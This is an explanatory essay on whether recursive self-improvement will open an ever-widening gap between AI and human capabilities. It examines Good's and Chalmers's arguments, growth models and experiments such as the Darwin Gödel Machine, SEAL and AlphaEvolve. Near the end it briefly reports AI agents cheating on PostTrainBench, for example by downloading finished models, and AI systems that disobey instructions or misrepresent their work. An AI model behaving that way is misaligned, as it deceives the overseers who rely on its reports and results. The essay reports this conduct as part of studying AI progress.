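# Self-improving AI and the gap between human and machine capabilities: what the claim requires

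## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, which can then help more. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the middle of the twentieth century, economists have modelled it, and by 2026 AI companies were publishing figures on how much their own systems contribute to their research. The strongest version of the claim is that each generation of machines will build a better one faster than the last, so machine capabilities will move further and further ahead of human ones. This version makes two predictions, one about the speed of AI progress and one about the gap between machines and people, and both depend on conditions that often go unstated.

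### Good's argument

The argument goes back to a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. (Many later quotations stop there. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* keeps the proviso: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to control it.)

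Given the definition, the reasoning supports the step to better machines but not the step to an explosion. Good had already predicted the explosion in a lecture at IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), saying that it "will clearly occur" once a good enough machine starts designing a better one. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one, after which an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow. Good gives no reason for the explosion in either passage.

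The step needs a reason, because each machine can be better than the last without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose that the first machine is 10% better than its human designers, that its successor adds 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine surpasses its maker, as Good supposed, but the whole line levels off about 21% above its starting point. Progress also slows down if every machine is a full 10% better than the last but takes a year longer to build than the one before. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time. Good's passage doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes.

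Good's argument also assumes a gap between human and machine from the start. His machine surpasses people at everything before the loop begins, and the explosion only widens the gap. The claim people make today is that self-improvement will produce a general gap, starting from systems that beat people at some tasks and lose to them at others. Even if Good is right about the explosion, his argument doesn't show that such systems would come to surpass people in general.

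### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to supply the missing step. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for artificial intelligence of at least human level, "AI+" for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
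3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++.

Each line includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. The timing is modest, since the first premise allows centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though Chalmers thinks that years would not be unreasonable for the later steps.

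Premise 3 is Good's step, and Chalmers supports it with a proof by induction. A machine that exceeds its creator by a certain ratio can produce a machine that exceeds it by the same ratio, and so on until the steps add up to superintelligence. Each step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence yield proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, a 10% gain always leads to at least another 10%. Chalmers's own example of how it might fail is a series of gains that shrinks from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. It might also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers.

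The reconstruction shows exactly where the gap in Good's argument lies but does not close it. Chalmers's defence of the thesis is fairly slight. He points out that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. This shows how much differences between designers can matter at one moment, but not that the next difference of the same size will matter as much once someone has made the easier discoveries. The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the argument at this point in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022). He argues that the hypothesis rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's defence does not overcome the case for doubt. Economists have since turned the dispute into one about the value of r, the return to research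 effort, which must exceed 1 for a fully automated loop to speed up.

Two refinements in the same paper fit present-day AI better than Good's picture does. First, the loop need not start at human level. It could start with a system well below that level, if the system could help produce a better one and the process repeated. Second, the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It needs some capacity G that amplifies itself, for which Chalmers suggests programming ability, and some capacity H that people care about and that rises when G rises. This makes the argument clearer, but the link from G to H is now a separate assumption, and a loop in programming might leave most other abilities unchanged.

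### Three senses of one term

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and others have since used it for different things. Two researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, sorted these uses in a short note. All of them involve feedback in which the capabilities of models help to improve models. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback. Nathan Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, so that the percentage gain per year keeps rising. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, require an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.

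Whether recursive self-improvement already exists depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, it has existed for years. Ord mentions AI systems that found better algorithms for training neural networks in 2016 and a faster way to multiply matrices in 2022. If only full autonomy counts, "we are not there yet", as Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026. Clark also distinguishes a "maximalist" version, in which an AI system builds its successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories. Cunningham records this distinction in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a survey of the wording from Good onwards.

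Some disagreements disappear once we specify which sense of "self-improvement" we mean. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* reports that Peter Bentley, a professor at University College London, dismissed as "nonsense" the idea that AI will magically start to generate better and better AIs by itself, but also said that self-improving computer systems have been around for decades. These remarks are consistent because he rejects full autonomy but accepts that systems can improve through feedback. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that researchers use the same terms, such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve", for very different ambitions, from a model that revises its own answers to a system that conducts AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) points out that even the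 word "self" is open to question, since a model that helps to build a different model has not obviously improved itself.

The broad sense of "recursive self-improvement" is better for testing the claim, because the narrow senses build part of the answer into the definition. Here the term means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which in turn help more, however strong the loop is and however much of the work people still do. Ord uses the term in nearly the same way. He includes systems that edit their own files, systems that build an entirely new AI, and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

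Two other terms mean something stronger. Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of AI progress into months or less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion more strictly, as capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Certain equations have this property, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects it to happen in the world, where some limit would presumably stop the process first.

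### How developers make a model, and how researchers measure it

A present-day AI model is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents, and the training program adjusts the weights after each error. In post-training, developers refine the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program makes whatever led to success more likely. Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Finally, they run it for users, a stage called inference, when the weights ordinarily don't change.

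All of this takes computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to make the model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to do the many trial runs that show researchers which ideas work. Today's feedback loop operates mostly in this research. Trishan Panch of Harvard's school of public health, in Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), lists the tasks that AI can take over from engineers: writing software, choosing training data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. Doing these tasks improves the next model rather than the one doing them, which is why the generation time matters.

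Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If this year's methods reach last year's level with a third of the compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. As one simple measure, Cunningham and colleagues give the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year. This is progress at matching an old, small model, and progress at the frontier may be faster or slower.

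The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output when that input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If Y = Xᵃ, the elasticity of Y with respect to X is a, so when a = 0.5, doubling X raises Y by about 41%. Elasticities are convenient for analyzing loops because they multiply. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises model capabilities by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capabilities raises the rate of new algorithmic discoveries by 0.8%. Then one trip around the loop turns a 1% gain in efficiency into a 0.4% gain in the rate of discovery. Cunningham and colleagues build their models from such products.

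Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. Multiplying the two elasticities eases this problem, because a change of scale that raises the first lowers the second by the same factor and leaves the product unchanged. One can therefore ask whether the loop is strong enough without agreeing on the true scale of intelligence, though one still needs some measure of capability to estimate each elasticity.

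Two measures are in common use. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. At that rate, a two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the system itself takes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. On this index, Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. They regard both measures as flawed, and neither was designed to measure a system's contribution to AI research.

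### The chain of conditions

With these concepts one can write out what the full claim requires:

1. AI systems can do the research that improves AI.
2. Their doing it speeds up the whole process, and not merely the tasks they take over.
3. Ideas do not get harder to find faster than research effort grows.
4. Compute, data and waiting time do not bind.
5. The gains reach abilities beyond AI research.
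6. Machines improve faster than people equipped with AI.

The first condition is not sufficient, even in theory, although Cunningham and colleagues observe that some writers have treated full automation of AI research as enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Even if AI systems instantly complete tasks that used to take up 40% of a project's time, the project finishes only about 1.7 times as fast if the rest takes as long as before. If they take over the whole project, diminishing returns may still cancel the gain. And if ideas stay plentiful, a laboratory may lack the compute to test them, or may choose to wait. Ta Nea reported in December 2026, for example, that Anthropic would wait two weeks before using any new advanced model to create successors.

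AI progress could also accelerate without the first four conditions. More capable models earn more money, which buys more compute, which trains more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to the discovery of better algorithms, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. Still, evidence that AI systems are poor researchers would not prove that AI progress must stay steady.

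The words "ever further" in the claim require the conditions to keep holding. But elasticities change as models improve and shortages appear, so a loop might be strong enough for two years and then too weak. A burst of a few years would require much less and would still be momentous. The METR note lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, from data to experiments, and finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming. It concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out, which is much weaker than expecting one.

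### Acceleration without a gap, and a gap without acceleration

The fifth and sixth conditions concern the gap between machines and people, which can grow without any self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Growth like that, sustained by more spending on training, would raise machine capabilities every year even if AI systems contributed nothing to AI research. People's unaided abilities would hardly change over the same period. Machines would steadily extend their lead on tasks where they are already ahead, but the gap would first have to close on tasks where people lead.

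Self-improvement can likewise have little effect outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, the skills that improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, the skills that matter in the rest of the world. Only the narrow ones contribute to further self-improvement. AI systems might become very good at shortening training runs, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result, yet improve only slowly at work whose quality takes months to judge. This is again the link from G to H. Chalmers suspected that enough abilities would rise together to make an explosion interesting, but he called the extent to which they would do so an open question.

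A self-improvement loop can also run for a time and then stop. Suppose that training a model involves two procedures that cost the same, and that AI systems can improve only one of them. If they reduce the cost of that one to nothing, training becomes twice as efficient, but it improves no further until they learn to improve the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and think it very likely that AI will help more with some parts of training than with others. While it lasts, a growth spurt could look much like the start of a larger improvement.

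Whether a gap opens depends on which people are compared with the machines. Chalmers fixed the human baseline at current standards and counted people with brain implants or other technological extensions of the mind as artificial. By that definition, people cannot keep up by adopting better tools, because anyone who does so is counted with the machines. If the comparison is instead with people who use AI, a person can hand the system the whole task, so the system working alone outperforms the pair only where the person slows the work, adds errors or rejects good results.

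## How does improving a model differ from improving AI research?

"Self-improvement" covers at least three kinds of work. A system can modify its own code, prompts or weights. It can improve one component of its successor, such as a routine used to train the next model. Or it can improve the process by which people and machines make successors, which includes choosing ideas, running experiments and building tools and training environments. Any of these can be recursive in the broad sense, but a better component usually gives a one-time gain, while a better research process speeds up all later improvements. The claim that machines will build better machines ever faster therefore depends mostly on improving the research process.

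### Systems that modify themselves

The strictest design for a self-modifying system exists only in theory. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. (The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formulas that refer to themselves.) The machine starts with two pieces of software, one that interacts with the environment and one that searches for proofs. It also holds a set of axioms. These describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function, which is typically the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It then works as follows:

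1. The proof searcher generates a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof about it.
2. The machine checks whether the proof establishes one particular theorem, namely that making this rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is.
3. If the proof fails, the search continues.
4. If it succeeds, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

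To prove the theorem in step 2, the machine has to show that rewriting its code now is better than keeping it and continuing to search, which might lead to a better rewrite later. It therefore can't accept a small improvement that rules out a larger one. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the available resources.

The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power would miss some useful rewrites. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs take too long to find. For present-day AI, this second limit rules out nearly every improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent, a language model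 that can read, write and run code. The tool would probably help, but it might confuse the agent, depending on how developers trained the model, and nobody knows how to prove which would happen.

Their own system replaces the proof with an experiment. It modifies the code around a language model, which supplies the model's tools and instructions and sets the order of its work. Developers often call this code a scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, and then repeats four steps:

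1. It picks a parent from an archive of all earlier working agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing offspring lower it, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a larger set.
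4. Every agent that still works enters the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of coding tasks in existing Python projects, up from 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were sensible engineering, such as letting agents view a file by line instead of all at once, or attempt a task several times and use a language model to select the best attempt. The archive also mattered, because the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent twice included an agent that did worse than its parent. A system that always kept the higher scorer would have abandoned that lineage.

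Some of the gain is probably due to luck. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the researchers used during the search, but only 30.7% on the full benchmark. When researchers test many agents on few tasks, the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. The SWE-bench scores also come from a subset of the benchmark, so they may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

The same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote every modification, so the system learned to get more out of an existing model but did not produce a new one. Zhang and colleagues note that the model's abilities limit what the system can achieve, and they leave retraining the model to future work. They also kept the rules for selecting parents and maintaining the archive fixed.

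Even so, the experiment includes a rare direct test of recursion. The researchers ran a second version in which only the original agent made modifications. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, and the full system overtook it. So the later agents seem to have been better at improving agents, not just better at the benchmark. A self-improvement loop needs this property, but 80 rounds can't show how long it would last. The researchers consider it an open question whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

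The improved scaffold also worked with other models. Zhang and colleagues found that the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the original agent and 59.5% in the evolved one. The scaffold raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini only from 23.0% to 33.0%. A laboratory can therefore keep such a gain when it changes models, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the model.

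Other systems avoid some of these restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that *Gödel Agent*, which came before the Darwin Gödel Machine, and *Hyperagents*, which came after it, make the modification procedure itself editable. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of whole lineages of agents, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task.

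### Systems that change their own weights

A model that changes its own weights might improve more than one that changes only its scaffold, which is the outer layer of an AI system. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model updates its own weights through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of the passage's implications. Standard training then updates the model's weights on this text. In the outer loop, the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning trains the model to write more useful kinds of self-edit.

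In the main experiment, a model with about seven billion weights answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%. When the model also trained on its own notes, it reached 39.7%. After two rounds of the outer loop it reached 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached with notes from the much larger GPT-4.1. A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark, and the self-edit specified training settings and ways to vary the examples. The success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but this result is limited because the experiment used only eight puzzles with five attempts each, and the researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings.

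SEAL improved quickly at first, but rounds after the second brought diminishing returns, and the model gradually forgot earlier passages as it absorbed new ones. It also needs questions with known answers for every passage. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that the model chooses only the training data and some settings, while the procedure that updates the weights stays fixed. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, can change the code but not the model.

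*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that changed itself without a training procedure. Within a single conversation, the model, which has 27 billion weights, diagnosed one of its own failures and edited the weights responsible. Its accuracy then rose by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen, in a comparison the researchers had fixed in advance. This is a very literal case of self-improvement, but a recursive loop would also require the edited model to be better at editing, which accuracy on those problems doesn't measure.

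### Better components for the next model

Companies have so far gained more from a less literal kind of self-improvement, in which an AI system improves a component that its successor will use. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that does this with Gemini models. AlphaEvolve keeps a population of computer programs. The language models propose changes to some of the better programs, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. A person typically supplies the evaluator, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, and so decides what counts as better.

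Google DeepMind reported several results from Google's own operations:

- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.
- A kernel, which is a low-level routine for one frequent operation on a chip, became 23% faster. This cut the training time of Gemini by 1%.
- A kernel for FlashAttention, a method that many language models use to relate words to one another, became up to 32.5% faster.
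- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google adopted it for a forthcoming AI chip.

These figures come from Google DeepMind itself. A year later, the company reported in an update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), that it had deployed such algorithms across critical parts of its infrastructure.

The second result is an example of a feedback loop, since Gemini models helped reduce the time needed to train Gemini models. It also shows that such a loop can be weak. If a 23% faster kernel saves 1% of the training time, the kernel must have taken up only about 5% of that time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%.

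Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, ran a small-scale version of the same idea in March 2026. His program, autoresearch, gives an AI agent the code that trains a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent forms a hypothesis, changes the code and trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes. The agent keeps the change if the model then predicts text better, and reverts it otherwise. In two days it tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. Together these cut the time to train a somewhat larger model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

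Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, points out that the agent was tuning a different and much less capable model, not improving itself. The training code was only 630 lines long, while the code for a frontier model is orders of magnitude larger. Karpathy accepted that the work would be more complex at scale but called it "just engineering", and predicted that all the leading laboratories would do it.

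Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, a family of methods that companies have used for years to automate model tuning. He replied that the older methods were far weaker because they didn't use a language model that can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. The methods do differ, but to the extent that AutoML already found improvements of this kind, those improvements are part of the past trend, and finding them with an agent won't make progress faster than that trend.

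### One-time gains and compounding gains

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate a low limit on improvement with a kernel that runs at 50% efficiency, or half the speed the hardware allows. The kernel can become at most twice as fast, no matter how capable the system that optimises it. Suppose instead that the research process becomes 10% faster. This doesn't improve any existing model, but next year's discoveries arrive sooner, and so do those of every year after it.

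We can show how much the difference matters by calculating how long algorithmic efficiency takes to triple ten times, assuming it triples every year. We also make the generous assumption that doubling the kernel's speed halves the cost of all training.

| Change | Time needed for ten triplings |
|---|---|
| None | 10 years |
| The kernel doubles in speed, once | 9 years 4 months |
| Research becomes 10% faster, once | 9 years 1 month |
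| Research becomes another 10% faster after every tripling | 6 years 9 months |

The faster kernel puts the laboratory between seven and eight months ahead, and that lead stays constant. The single 10% gain in research speed gives almost no lead at first, but its lead grows and passes the kernel's after a little more than six years. So over a short period, a large one-time gain can be worth more than a modest improvement in the research process.

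Only the last row describes an acceleration. A single 10% speedup in research raises the pace of progress, which then stays constant. For the pace to keep rising, each advance in AI must speed up research again, by enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of the next advance. If the pattern in the last row continued forever, infinitely many triplings would occur within 11 years. Ord shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero, which is hard to imagine for any process that includes real experiments.

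A component can also improve the process if researchers use it in their work. When a training run takes 1.80 hours instead of 2.02, a researcher can do 12% more runs in the same time, and some of those runs may lead to further discoveries. The 0.7% of computing power that Google recovered can also go to experiments. But each of these gains speeds up research once, as in the third row. Reaching the fourth row would take a steady supply of such gains.

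AI systems can improve the research process more directly by doing research tasks. According to Google DeepMind, optimising a kernel used to take experts weeks, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. This may matter more than the 1% saving in training time, because it applies to every kernel the company optimises from now on. However, it speeds up only kernel engineering, and it doesn't show how much faster a whole laboratory would work. Karpathy wants to go further, with many agents that explore different ideas in parallel, like a research community rather than a single PhD student, and test the most promising ideas on larger and larger models.

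### Why progress on one component stalls

A simple equation shows how a growth spurt runs out. Cunningham and colleagues consider two necessary procedures whose computing costs add up, of which AI improves only the second. If A is overall algorithmic efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two procedures, then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

Each term is a cost in compute.

The elasticity of A with respect to A₂ equals A/A₂, which is the second procedure's share of the total resources used. If that procedure accounts for 90% of the total, a 1% gain in its efficiency raises overall efficiency by about 0.9%. As the procedure becomes more efficient, its share falls, so each further 1% gain raises overall efficiency by less and the feedback weakens.

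Some illustrative numbers show what this does to a loop. Let the first procedure cost 10 units of compute and the second 90. Suppose that the percentage rate at which AI improves the second procedure is proportional to A/√A₂. The A on top means that more efficient training gives better models, which find improvements faster, and the √A₂ below means that improvements get harder to find as the procedure gets better. If the second procedure were the whole of training, A and A₂ would be the same thing and the rate would be proportional to √A, so progress would accelerate without end. With both procedures, it goes differently:

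| Efficiency of second procedure (start = 1) | Total cost | Overall efficiency (start = 1) | Second procedure's share of cost | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 40 | 2.5 | 75% | 1.20 |
| 10 | 19 | 5.3 | 47% | 0.88 |
| 30 | 13 | 7.7 | 23% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 8% | 0.08 |

Overall progress accelerates at first and peaks in the second row, where it is 20% faster than at the start. Someone who measured the loop at this point would correctly find that it was speeding up with no growth in outside inputs. By the time the second procedure is 100 times as efficient as at the start, overall progress has fallen to 8% of its original rate. Total efficiency can never exceed ten times its starting value, because the first procedure still uses 10 units.

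The result depends on AI never learning to improve the first procedure. If it does, the ceiling rises and the spurt can resume. A long series of spurts, each on a different component, could also keep progress fast for years. The model therefore doesn't predict that AI progress will stall, but it does show that fast progress on the components where AI already helps is poor evidence about the others. The key question is whether the slow parts of training have also begun to improve faster.

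### Which advances a computer can check

AI systems will probably help most where checking a result takes few resources, because they can then try many changes and keep the few that work. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains in inference efficiency and elicitation (getting the best performance out of a finished model) than in designing new architectures. Karpathy made a similar point more optimistically, writing that agents can work on any metric that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute such as training a smaller network.

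AlphaEvolve's successes fit this pattern. A computer checks a faster kernel by running it and timing it. Engineers can verify that a simplified circuit still computes the same function. The system also found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, and a computer can confirm this result exactly.

Checking takes longer for other kinds of improvement. Zweiger and colleagues needed 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate each self-edit, and each of Karpathy's experiments took about five minutes. The Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce and test 80 agents, two at a time, or roughly eight hours per agent. A new architecture can take much longer, because an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Testing it on small models first saves compute, but nobody can confirm that it works in a large model without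 training one. Karpathy's 20 changes also worked in a larger model, though that model was still small.

A test that is easy to run can also measure the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes that raise a benchmark score may introduce vulnerabilities the benchmark doesn't detect, and that repeated self-modification could amplify them. They treat benchmark gains as necessary but insufficient evidence of progress. Training environments have the same problem, since a model can do well in one without learning the intended skill.

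Improvements to the research process are perhaps the hardest to check. Researchers cannot tell whether a system chooses better research ideas than people do until the projects finish, and a few successes or failures may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues could compare an improving modifier with a fixed one because each generation took only hours. To make the same comparison, a laboratory would have to run some of its research with last year's AI systems and wait to see which teams discovered more.

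## How much of AI research can AI systems do?

AI systems now write most of the code at leading AI companies and run many of the experiments, while people still choose the questions and decide which results to trust. Epoch AI divides the work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents by these phases. Between January and August 2026, the output grew in every phase, notably in technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. The amount of text is a poor measure of importance, since a one-sentence decision can commit a team for months. But the pattern fits OpenAI's account that people still set priorities and judge which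 ideas to pursue.

### Code, experiments and debugging

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure covers lines that reached production and that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Neither number measures how much of the thinking Claude did, because the code counts as Claude's whether an engineer specified the change in detail or only described a goal.

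A better measure of independence is how often Claude succeeds without correction. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic puts the success rate at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged the sessions, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. These problems make the exact level uncertain, but they are less likely to explain a 50-point rise.

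Debugging has changed in a similar way. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

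AI agents still fail at some AI research tasks. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. They add that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work.

### Controlled tests

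Examples from daily work rarely allow a fair comparison, because people seldom give the same task to a person and a machine. RE-Bench (2024) was an early attempt at such a comparison. In it, AI agents and human experts attempt the same seven research-engineering problems in machine learning under time limits. METR still includes these problems in the larger collection it uses to measure time horizons.

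Anthropic gives every Claude model it releases the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must still pass the original tests for correct results. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

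Anthropic calls this performance superhuman, but also warns that the speedup depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Engineers have already optimised the code that trains a frontier model, so a 52x speedup is unlikely there. The human figure is also for less than a day of work, and a person with several weeks might get well past 4x. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all started from the same code, and it shows very rapid improvement at a task with a fixed goal and an instant score.

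*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a larger piece of the research process. Each agent received a small model that had only been pretrained, a benchmark to improve on, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a high-end AI chip. The agent had to find its own data, choose a training method and write all the code. There were 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks. The rules forbade training on the test questions or submitting a different model, and a language model checked for cheating. Some agents cheated, for example by downloading a finished model instead of training their own, and those runs received the starting model's score.

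The best agent in March 2026 was Claude Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The versions that the developers had post-trained themselves averaged 51.1%. Progress had been quick, since Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%. But the averages hide large differences between the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Untrained model, standard prompt | Untrained model, examples in the prompt | Trained by Claude Opus 4.6 | Developers' own version |
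|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
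| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

An untrained model does much better if its prompt includes a few worked examples. Claude's ten hours of training improved scores by about five points more than adding examples did, on average, and the entire lead came from function calling, in which a model has to write a correctly formatted request to a piece of software. On the other six benchmarks together, the trained models did slightly worse than untrained models with examples. So most of what the agents achieved was teaching the models a format.

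An AI agent can beat professionals at improving a model on a narrow target. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised one of Google's small models to 89% on a function-calling benchmark, compared with 67% for Google's own version. However, the agent was optimizing only for that benchmark, while Google was building a general-purpose model.

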